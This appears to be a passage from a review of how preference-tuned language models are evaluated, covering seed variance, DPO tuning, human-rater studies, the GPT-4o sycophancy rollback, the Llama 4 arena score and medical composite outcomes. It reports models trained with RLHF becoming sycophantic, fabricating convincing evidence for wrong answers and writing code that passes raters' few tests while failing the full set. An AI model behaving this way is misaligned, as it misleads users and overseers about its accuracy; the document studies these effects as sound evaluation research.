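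*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that when only the seed changed and the data, settings and test questions stayed the same, fine-tuned models' scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error. These models were not preference-tuned, but if the same ratio held for an AlpacaEval win rate near 50%, the margin for a single training run would be nearly 8 points instead of 3.5.

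Some gains recur across random seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares a new method, GAPO, with SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, over three seeds. SimPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate averaged 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, and GAPO's averaged 38.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. GAPO's length-controlled lead was 3.5 points on two seeds and 2.3 on the other. The averages exclude the seed used during development, which might have favoured GAPO. Three seeds is a small sample, but a lead on all three is much better evidence than the same lead from a single run.

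### Reproducing RLHF

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues from scratch. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. As in the original experiment, larger models produced better summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had reported 61% for their smaller model, but they used human judges and different models, so the reproduction supports their conclusion but does not confirm the 61% figure.

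The smallest models were much less reliable. Two of the 1B runs scored higher on the reward model than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These models had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The 1B reward models probably contributed, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. A team that trained a single 1B model could have reported a success or a collapse, depending on the seed.

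Huang and colleagues also list more than twenty implementation details that a reproduction has to get right. For example, many programs use the same marker to end a text and to fill unused space. Training then ignores the marker, so the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing. Automated judges tend to favour longer answers, so a detail like this could affect a win rate even though it isn't part of the method.

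### Giving DPO and its rivals equal tuning

A new method can beat DPO because it is better or because the researchers chose poor settings for DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the settings matter. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of β and the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. For the 4B model, the best combination scored 295 Elo points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons between the two. DPO's improvement over the starting model was 176 points (a 73.3% win rate), and the worst settings made the model score lower than it did before training.

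Copying DPO's settings from an earlier paper does not solve the problem. Mahadik and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings, and with the 8B and 14B models, the combination that did best on one preference dataset did worst on another. They used a single seed for each combination, so luck accounts for some of the 295-point range, but a range that wide could easily hide or create a difference between methods.

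Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods the same way, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, had no β in their original form. Adding one raised ORPO's win rate on summarisation by 7 points and ASFT's by 43, so most of ASFT's apparent weakness came from the missing β.

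Earlier papers had reported advantages over DPO, but many of these disappeared after tuning. Seven of the eight tuned methods beat human-written summaries between 90% and 93% of the time, and ASFT did so 87% of the time. The test used 500 summaries, so a score near 91% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to rank the seven.

The one remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise methods. The pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) train on the gap between the better and the worse answer, while the other four, the pointwise methods, push the better answer up and the worse one down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one separates the scores the most, which gives a p-value of 1/70,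 or 0.014. The same split appeared with a Mistral model but not clearly with a smaller Llama.

The best result from two dozen settings will be partly due to luck, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings on AlpacaEval. Every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on the 8B model. The pairwise methods differed little from one another. SimPO and ORPO scored 21.5% and 20.9% on Arena-Hard, against 19.0% for DPO, but the intervals around these scores overlap.

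Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a larger comparison with less tuning. Li trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times with its published default settings, and tested them on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, rather than by preference comparison. None of the variants significantly beat DPO after correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

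That result is weaker evidence that the methods are equal than it first appears. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, a difference that did not reach significance after correction. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs per method the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about seven or eight points. Rankings from small models also may not hold for larger ones. In a separate comparison, SimPO was the worst of the five main offline methods at 1.5B parameters and the best at 7B.

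In the first version of the experiments in Li's paper, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The program had fed in the training examples in the same order regardless of the seed, so the three runs were identical. After the fix, three new runs averaged 49.1%, and their scores differed. A standard deviation of zero over several seeds is more likely to result from a bug than from a perfectly stable method.

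### Whether the same behaviours change again

Two training runs can earn the same overall score with different strengths. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out sequences of one to six physical events, and reports each length separately for models tuned with two seeds. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, but on four-event sequences one scored 57% and the other 55%. That is only four questions out of 200. Two runs of KTO, the method that learns from single answers, differed much more:

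| Sequences | KTO, first seed | KTO, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Three events | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Four events | 35.0% | 41.5% |
| Five events | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| Six events | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Overall | 47.8% | 50.3% |

The overall scores differ by 2.5 points, while the scores for four and five events differ by 6.5. Someone who saw only the overall scores would underestimate how much the seed affected these tasks. Overall scores could also hide the seed's effect on refusals or flattery. Differences between runs may explain the two conflicting safety results for one model in SOS-Bench.

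Researchers who measure a behaviour directly can check whether a change in it recurs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this for party, one of the attributes it studies. The experiment repeats five training sequences on three models, with three seeds each, and compares how much the models' agreement scores vary between seeds. DPO's results varied the least on all three models. A researcher could have found similarly stable win rates without learning whether the models' values had shifted in the same direction each time.

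Tuning also complicates reproduction, because the best settings depend on what the researcher wants to improve. For Mahadik and colleagues' 4B model, the learning rate that did best on chat benchmarks was a fifth of the one that did best on tests with known answers. Two teams could both tune DPO carefully, one by win rate and the other by accuracy, and end up with models that behave differently. To check whether it had reproduced either result, a later team would need the scores for separate behaviours, along with the settings, the seeds and the measure each original team used to choose its final model.

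## Experiments with human raters

Human raters might avoid the biases of automated judges, which favour longer answers, among other things. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this because it measured both how much people preferred newly tuned models and how the models' behaviour had changed.

### Four models, compared blind

In 2023, 1,500 people rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM, which links each rating to the rater's background and wishes. Kirk and colleagues tuned models on those ratings and invited the same people back two years later. The 530 who returned were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. They compared four models:

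- the original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Meta had already preference-tuned
- a pooled model, which is the original after DPO on everybody's ratings
- a personalised model, trained with a version of DPO that also learns a numerical code for each participant and adds it to that person's prompts
- a prompted model, which had no further training but received a written description of the participant

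The experiment therefore measures what a further round of preference tuning adds to a model that has already had one.

Participants never knew which of the four models was which. Each participant completed four rounds, one each on their values, a controversial issue, their emotional wellbeing and any subject they liked. In each round they typed an opening prompt, saw all four models' answers side by side and chose a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

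| | Original | Pooled | Personalised | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen as favourite | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Win rate against the original, estimated from rankings | – | 58% | 59% | 43% |
| Rating, compared with the original | – | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, compared with the original | – | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

People preferred both tuned models on every measure. The 95% intervals for the two rating gains are 3.0 to 5.7 points and 4.5 to 7.1 points. The payments are weaker evidence than real purchases, since nobody bought a subscription, but they rank the models in the same order.

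Most of the gain came from training on the pooled preferences of a varied group of people. Tailoring the model to each person added little. The personalised model's ratings were 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, and the rankings showed no reliable difference between the two.

The ratings also depend on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 7% of conversations included an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model failed most often. When a model failed on its first turn, participants rated it about 56 points lower. The figures in the table are adjusted for these failures. Without the adjustment, the pooled model's lead over the original would be 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

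Participants' behaviour only loosely matched their stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These measures identified the same top model as the rankings, ratings and payments only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The personalised model got slightly more attention than the original, but the pooled model did not.

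### How the preferred models had changed

To find out how tuning had changed the models' behaviour, Kirk and colleagues had an automated grader, GPT-5.4, score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant agreeing excessively, giving unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete advice that fitted the user's situation.

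The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity. They scored slightly lower (−0.11) on willingness to take a clear position, and they wrote about 300 more characters per conversation, an increase of roughly a third. Refusals did not differ between the models.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated how each trait was related to the ratings when the other traits and the length of the conversation stayed the same. Conversations that scored one point higher on specificity had ratings 4.88 points higher. The figure was 2.25 points for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each of these by the change in the trait gives a rough idea of how much of the preference it could account for:

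| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

These products are only illustrative, because they are based on correlations and don't measure causes. The trait changes in the table compare the two tuned models with the original and prompted models together, and the rating gain on that basis is about 6.9 points. The gains of 4.3 and 5.8 points are against the original model alone. The four products add up to 6.0, and sycophancy's product is about a sixth of the 6.9-point gain.

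Causes may run in both directions, which is a reason for caution. Someone who is enjoying a conversation may write more warmly and draw warmer replies from the model. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this when they followed conversations turn by turn. When a user became one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was on average 0.15 points more sycophantic. The model's sycophancy also predicted a rise in the user's, though a smaller one. An evaluation that collects one answer per prompt would miss this escalation.

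The choice of a favourite opening answer avoids that difficulty, because all four models replied to the same prompt and the user had not yet responded. Each extra point of specificity multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.28, and each extra point of sycophancy multiplied them by 1.10. The figure for relationship-seeking was 1.07, which could be due to chance. Length mattered most, with every 100 extra characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. The tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, and the original model's averaged 306.

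After a correction for length, the pooled model had no detectable advantage in these opening choices, and the personalised model kept a small one. The same correction reduced the rating gains for whole conversations from 4.3 to 2.5 points for the pooled model and from 5.8 to 3.3 for the personalised model. That reduction is harder to interpret, since people may talk longer with a model they like. But the opening choices suggest that human raters reward length, as automated judges do.

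The trait scores come from an automated grader, GPT-5.4. Kirk and colleagues had it score 50 conversations three times on each trait, and its scores were consistent, but people might distinguish friendly agreement from sycophancy differently. An experiment that changed one trait at a time, like the one Feuer and colleagues ran on automated judges, would be better evidence of what people reward.

### Whether people are right to prefer these traits

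A defender of human preferences can reply that these changes are improvements. Specificity had the largest product in the table, and most people asking for advice prefer advice that fits their circumstances. When participants described in writing how an AI should behave, the share who asked for personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. A longer answer may contain something useful, and a person who wants to talk about stress may reasonably prefer a warm reply to a detached one.

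This reply is convincing for specificity and some of the warmth. It is weaker for sycophancy, because the grader's definition covered only excessive agreement and flattery. Even so, sycophancy levels were modest. The personalised model had the highest average score of the four, at 3.1 out of 10.

Whether these changes harm people is a separate question. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that sycophantic AI makes people less considerate towards others, and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can make them emotionally attached. OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it judged too flattering. But the PRISM-X sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, which is too short to measure effects that take weeks to appear.

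The experiment most clearly shows the value of disclosing trait scores. With them, the makers of a companion app and an essay-feedback tool could each decide whether the tuned model suited their product, without anyone first settling whether warmth in a chatbot is good or bad.

### Errors that raters miss

Raters can prefer a wrong answer because they have not noticed that it is wrong. Kirk and colleagues did not score factual accuracy, but two earlier studies did.

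In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters check 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusal. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the prompt had much smaller effects. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, too few to show much about how raters would treat it.

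Raters may give factual errors little weight because finding them takes time, whereas a refusal is obvious. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from everything else. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. This resembles the halo effect that may influence automated judges.

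In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves and compared their results with the raters'. The raters missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the raters found more.

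Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. If people reward confidence, preference tuning could make models sound surer without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality scores, but the models differed in many other ways.

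*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Human raters judged whether each answer was correct and earned more when they were right. They had three minutes for each passage question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

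| Task and source of reward in training | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of correctness | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing. Wen and colleagues found that the passage model had become better at inventing convincing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The program-writing model produced code that was harder to read and often passed the few tests the raters wrote while failing the full set.

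Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) offer a different explanation for these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the published code and found that the passage model had trained on only the opening of each passage. By their estimate, the opening was too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was correct.

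Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first row of the table with the full passages, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main obstacle to learning. The fault was milder in the program-writing task, where about a third of the problems were cut short. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters often cannot check everything either, but the original paper does not mention this.

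Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human raters or retrain the models in the other two rows. Their criticism concerns why the models became misleading. It does not change the finding that attentive raters, paid to be accurate, approved many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones. The study therefore still shows that human approval can rise without a gain in accuracy, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers give both the model and the reward model the information they need.

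### Replacing people with simulated users

Participant pay alone came to about £5,500 in PRISM-X, at £12 an hour, and few teams could repeat such an experiment for every new model. Many researchers instead use language models to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o imitate each participant, using the person's background, values and written wishes. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

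Averaged over all rounds, the simulated rankings closely matched the human ones. The version that held its own conversations put the four models in the same order as people did. The version that read real conversations differed only in swapping the two tuned models, which people had rated almost equally. This is a fairly easy test, because there were only four models to rank.

For individuals the match was much worse. The simulated user's first choice matched the real person's in 40% of rounds when it read the real conversations and in 32% when it held its own. Random guessing would match in 25%. People are not perfectly consistent either, as the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 69% of rounds. The gap between 40% and 69% is still large, and it matters most to anyone who wants to know which users an update would suit.

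Some of the simulated choices depended on the order in which the models were listed, not on their answers. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as the best in 45% of rounds and the last in only 7%. Human raters chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it still distorted many individual rankings.

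Simulated users also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-4o, which played the users, flattered the models far more than real participants did, and the models' replies scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy than in conversations with people. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.50 points associated with tuning. A developer who measured sycophancy only in simulated conversations could therefore misjudge how sycophantic the model is with real users.

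The simulated users favoured long, specific and sycophantic conversations in their rankings about as strongly as people did. So they agree with people about which model is best partly because they reward the same traits.

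## Two cases from released models

Kirk and colleagues measured a rise in sycophancy in an experiment with volunteers. Two companies had related problems with public releases in April 2025. OpenAI shipped a ChatGPT update that had scored well in testing but flattered its users, and Meta advertised a new model with the arena score of a different version.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's flagship model, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made and tested these updates. During reinforcement learning, several signals rate each answer, for example on whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up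 and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

OpenAI then checked the new model in four ways. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used it. The side-by-side choices amount to a win rate judged by users, and these users seemed to like the update. Expert testers also talked with the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

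No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for its models, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but its numbers were good, and OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Lambert (2025), in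 *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the whole episode at about three and a half days.

In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since users sometimes reward agreement. Neither of the company's accounts describes retraining the model without that data, so it is uncertain how much of the change in behaviour the data caused.

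Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. People who press the thumbs-up button are judging replies to their own messages, and the PRISM participants whose ratings Kirk and colleagues used for tuning did the same.

### Whether a breakdown by topic would have helped

Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An overall win rate can hide such a failure. If personal conversations made up 10% of use, the new model could win only 30% of comparisons there and 55% everywhere else, and its overall win rate would still be 52.5%. Splitting the win rate by topic would reveal the failure.

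But users might have preferred the flattering answers in personal conversations too. The win rate would then have been above 50% in every category, and breaking preferences down by topic would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to measure sycophancy directly, by reading the answers or having an automated grader score them. OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

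### Sycophancy in OpenAI's later reports

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and explain known limitations when announcing updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a new model before its general release.

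Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy as a separate result. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT use, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. Lower scores are better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common in the fast version than in GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

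These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The section gives no unit for the scores and no starting rate for the percentages, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was before or after. It compares GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version in use at the time and gives no score for the withdrawn update. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the model may partly have learned to score well with the grader. However, the fall in sycophancy in real conversations suggests that the change went beyond the test set.

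The same card reports other behaviours separately. The fast GPT-5 had a 26% lower rate of factual errors than GPT-4o and handled requests for illicit help more safely. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content violations to be low in severity.

OpenAI has since concentrated on a related problem, emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a model update launched in October 2025, introduced an evaluation for it. The safety evaluations in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations, but they include no sycophancy score. The safety evaluations in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, do not include one either. Emotional reliance overlaps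 with sycophancy, but a model could discourage users from depending on it and still praise their bad business plans. OpenAI may well measure sycophancy internally, since it promised to add the tests to its release process and did not promise to publish the results.

OpenAI has also looked for ways to find problems that nobody thought to test for. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with a new model's answers in place of the old ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used this method to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Across several releases, its typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The announcement does not name sycophancy among the 20, but the method could in principle estimate the rate of any behaviour common enough to appear in the sample.

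A method like this is needed because the next unwanted change may not resemble the last one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) mentions a later case in which flawed personality training made OpenAI's models bring up goblins far too often, which a sycophancy score would not have caught.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block the use of a model, even inside the company. OpenAI introduced them for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are evidence that it now blocks releases over misaligned actions, but weaker evidence that it would block one because testers found a chatbot's personality slightly off.

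### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena (as the public arena was then called) for an "experimental chat version". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People who tried the downloadable model soon noticed that it wrote differently from the one in the arena. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, pointed out that, by Meta's own wording, the two were different models. The article called the results "fake", which goes too far, because arena visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers. But its score was not evidence about the model Meta released.

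Meta had not hidden the difference entirely. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was accurate. But visitors were not told that the results did not apply to the freely available model. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's documents, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in the model's technical documentation.

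On 8 April the arena's operator said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had described that version as "optimized for conversationality". The operator published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons, added the public version to the arena and updated its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". AINews reported that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

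### How the two versions differed

The published comparisons included the prompts, the answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The data also allowed Findeis and colleagues to compare the experimental model with the public version more systematically after the experimental model was no longer available. They gave the public version the same prompts and had an automated judge decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait.

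Their measure, called strength, works out as the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the public version did. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall difference. The main table lists the five largest differences in each direction:

| Trait | Strength for the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
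| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

The first row shows that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. Errors by the judge are very unlikely to explain differences this large. The smaller differences are less certain, because the confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for any bias in the judge. The table also doesn't show which version was more accurate.

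Arena voters tend to favour several of these traits. When Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 arena conversations from 2024, the traits most associated with winning answers were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11). Concise answers tended to lose (−0.09). The experimental version's style therefore probably helped its rank, but the correlations cannot show by how much, and the two versions may also have differed in ability.

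The public version might still be the better choice for some purposes, such as a customer-service tool, because its answers were shorter and more formal and it followed the requested format slightly more often.

### A missing measure and a different model

The two cases call for different remedies. OpenAI tested the model it released but had no measure of sycophancy, the behaviour that went wrong. Measuring it might have revealed the problem before release. Meta's headline score came from an experimental version it did not release, so even a complete behaviour profile of that version would have misled people about the public one. Readers needed the exact name of the version tested and a score for the version they could download.

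Both episodes show that an unwanted change, or a large difference in behaviour, can accompany a good overall score. They don't indicate how often this happens, because they became public when users noticed something odd within days, and nobody has counted the updates that went well or those that made a model worse without anyone noticing.

It is also uncertain whether a separate score would have changed OpenAI's decision. The company overruled a warning from its testers, and it might have accepted a modest rise in sycophancy in exchange for happier users. A measured decline does not always stop a release. In the August 2026 report on GPT-5.6, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining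 that it had seen no such increase in tests with real users and would keep monitoring. That may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations were deliberately harder than ordinary use. Outsiders can at least question the decision because OpenAI published the score.

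## What medicine learned about composite outcomes and percentage reductions

Clinical trials had this reporting problem long before chatbots existed. A drug can prevent one kind of harm and cause another, and a single measure of success may not show either. Medical researchers have since written rules for reporting such results and have studied how readers misjudge percentages.

### Several events in one outcome

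A composite outcome combines several events into one measure, and a patient counts as having the outcome as soon as any of them happens. Heart trials often combine heart attack, stroke and death from heart disease. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) explains that a trial with a composite outcome needs fewer patients, less time and less money to detect a difference, because more patients have at least one of the events than have any particular one.

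One of their examples is a trial led by the cardiologist Adnan Kastrati. It compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, bivalirudin and heparin, in 4,570 patients who were having a narrowed heart artery opened. The composite outcome covered four events in the following 30 days:

| Event | Bivalirudin (2,289 patients) | Heparin (2,281 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 3 (0.1%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| Heart attack | 128 (5.6%) | 110 (4.8%) |
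| Urgent repeat procedure | 19 (0.8%) | 17 (0.7%) |
| Major bleeding | 70 (3.1%) | 104 (4.6%) |
| Any of the four | 190 (8.3%) | 199 (8.7%) |

The last row shows almost no difference between the drugs, but for every 1,000 patients, the bivalirudin group had about 15 fewer major bleeds and 8 more heart attacks. Only the difference in bleeding was statistically significant. The true difference in heart attacks could plausibly lie anywhere between 5 fewer and 21 more per 1,000. MDedge's *Bivalirudin, Unfractionated Heparin Equal for PCI*, a news report on the trial, describes heparin's advantage on heart problems as a trend. The trial's abstract, *Bivalirudin versus unfractionated heparin during percutaneous coronary intervention* (2008), concludes that bivalirudin brought no net clinical benefit but did reduce major bleeding, which a doctor needs to know when treating someone who bleeds easily.

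A composite can also mislead when one event is much more common than the others. In the DREAM trial, 11.6% of people taking the drug rosiglitazone developed diabetes or died, compared with 26.0% of those taking a placebo. Nearly all the benefit came from fewer cases of diabetes, as 30 people died in one group and 33 in the other. In another trial, LIFE, the blood-pressure drug losartan reduced a composite of stroke, heart attack and cardiovascular death by 13% compared with an older drug. Strokes fell by 25%, but there were slightly more heart attacks (198 against 188), a difference that could be due to chance.

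Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues recommend asking whether any composite's components matter about equally to patients, whether the more and less important ones occur about equally often, and whether the treatment probably affects them all to a similar degree. The effects were similar in a trial of the drug ramipril, which reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20% to 32% each, so the composite was a fair summary.

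An AI win rate usually does badly on all three. A dangerous medical error matters far more than a stiff tone. Differences in tone and length appear in most pairs of answers, while dangerous errors are rare. Preference tuning can also improve one behaviour while worsening another, as when the Magpie model in SOS-Bench became safer but lost world knowledge.

### The rule on components

Medicine's main reporting standard is CONSORT, a checklist for articles about randomised trials. Its official guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, instructs researchers to describe every component of a composite as a secondary outcome. Articles should also give the results of every primary and secondary outcome for each group, with the number of participants analysed, the estimated effect and its margin of error, according to the checklist (CONSORT, 2025). Together, these instructions mean that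 an article should report each component as fully as the composite.

Drug regulators have similar rules for composite outcomes. According to Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration wants researchers to examine each component and always report the results. A company that wants to claim an effect on one component must plan that analysis in advance. The European Medicines Agency adds that a treatment should at least not worsen the most important components. The agency also restricts the claims in product information, so the makers of rosiglitazone could not use the DREAM trial to claim that the drug prevented deaths.

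A 2008 review of published trials with composite outcomes found that most had combined components unreasonably, defined them poorly and reported them inadequately.

### The win ratio

Reporting components separately leaves readers to decide how much each one matters. In 2012 the statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced a method that makes part of that decision openly and in advance. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, describe how it works:

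1. The researchers rank the outcomes by importance, for example death first and admission to hospital second.
2. They pair every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group.
3. In each pair, they look at the period for which they followed both patients. If either died, the one who lived longer wins. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither went to hospital, the pair is a tie.
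4. They divide the new treatment's wins by its losses.

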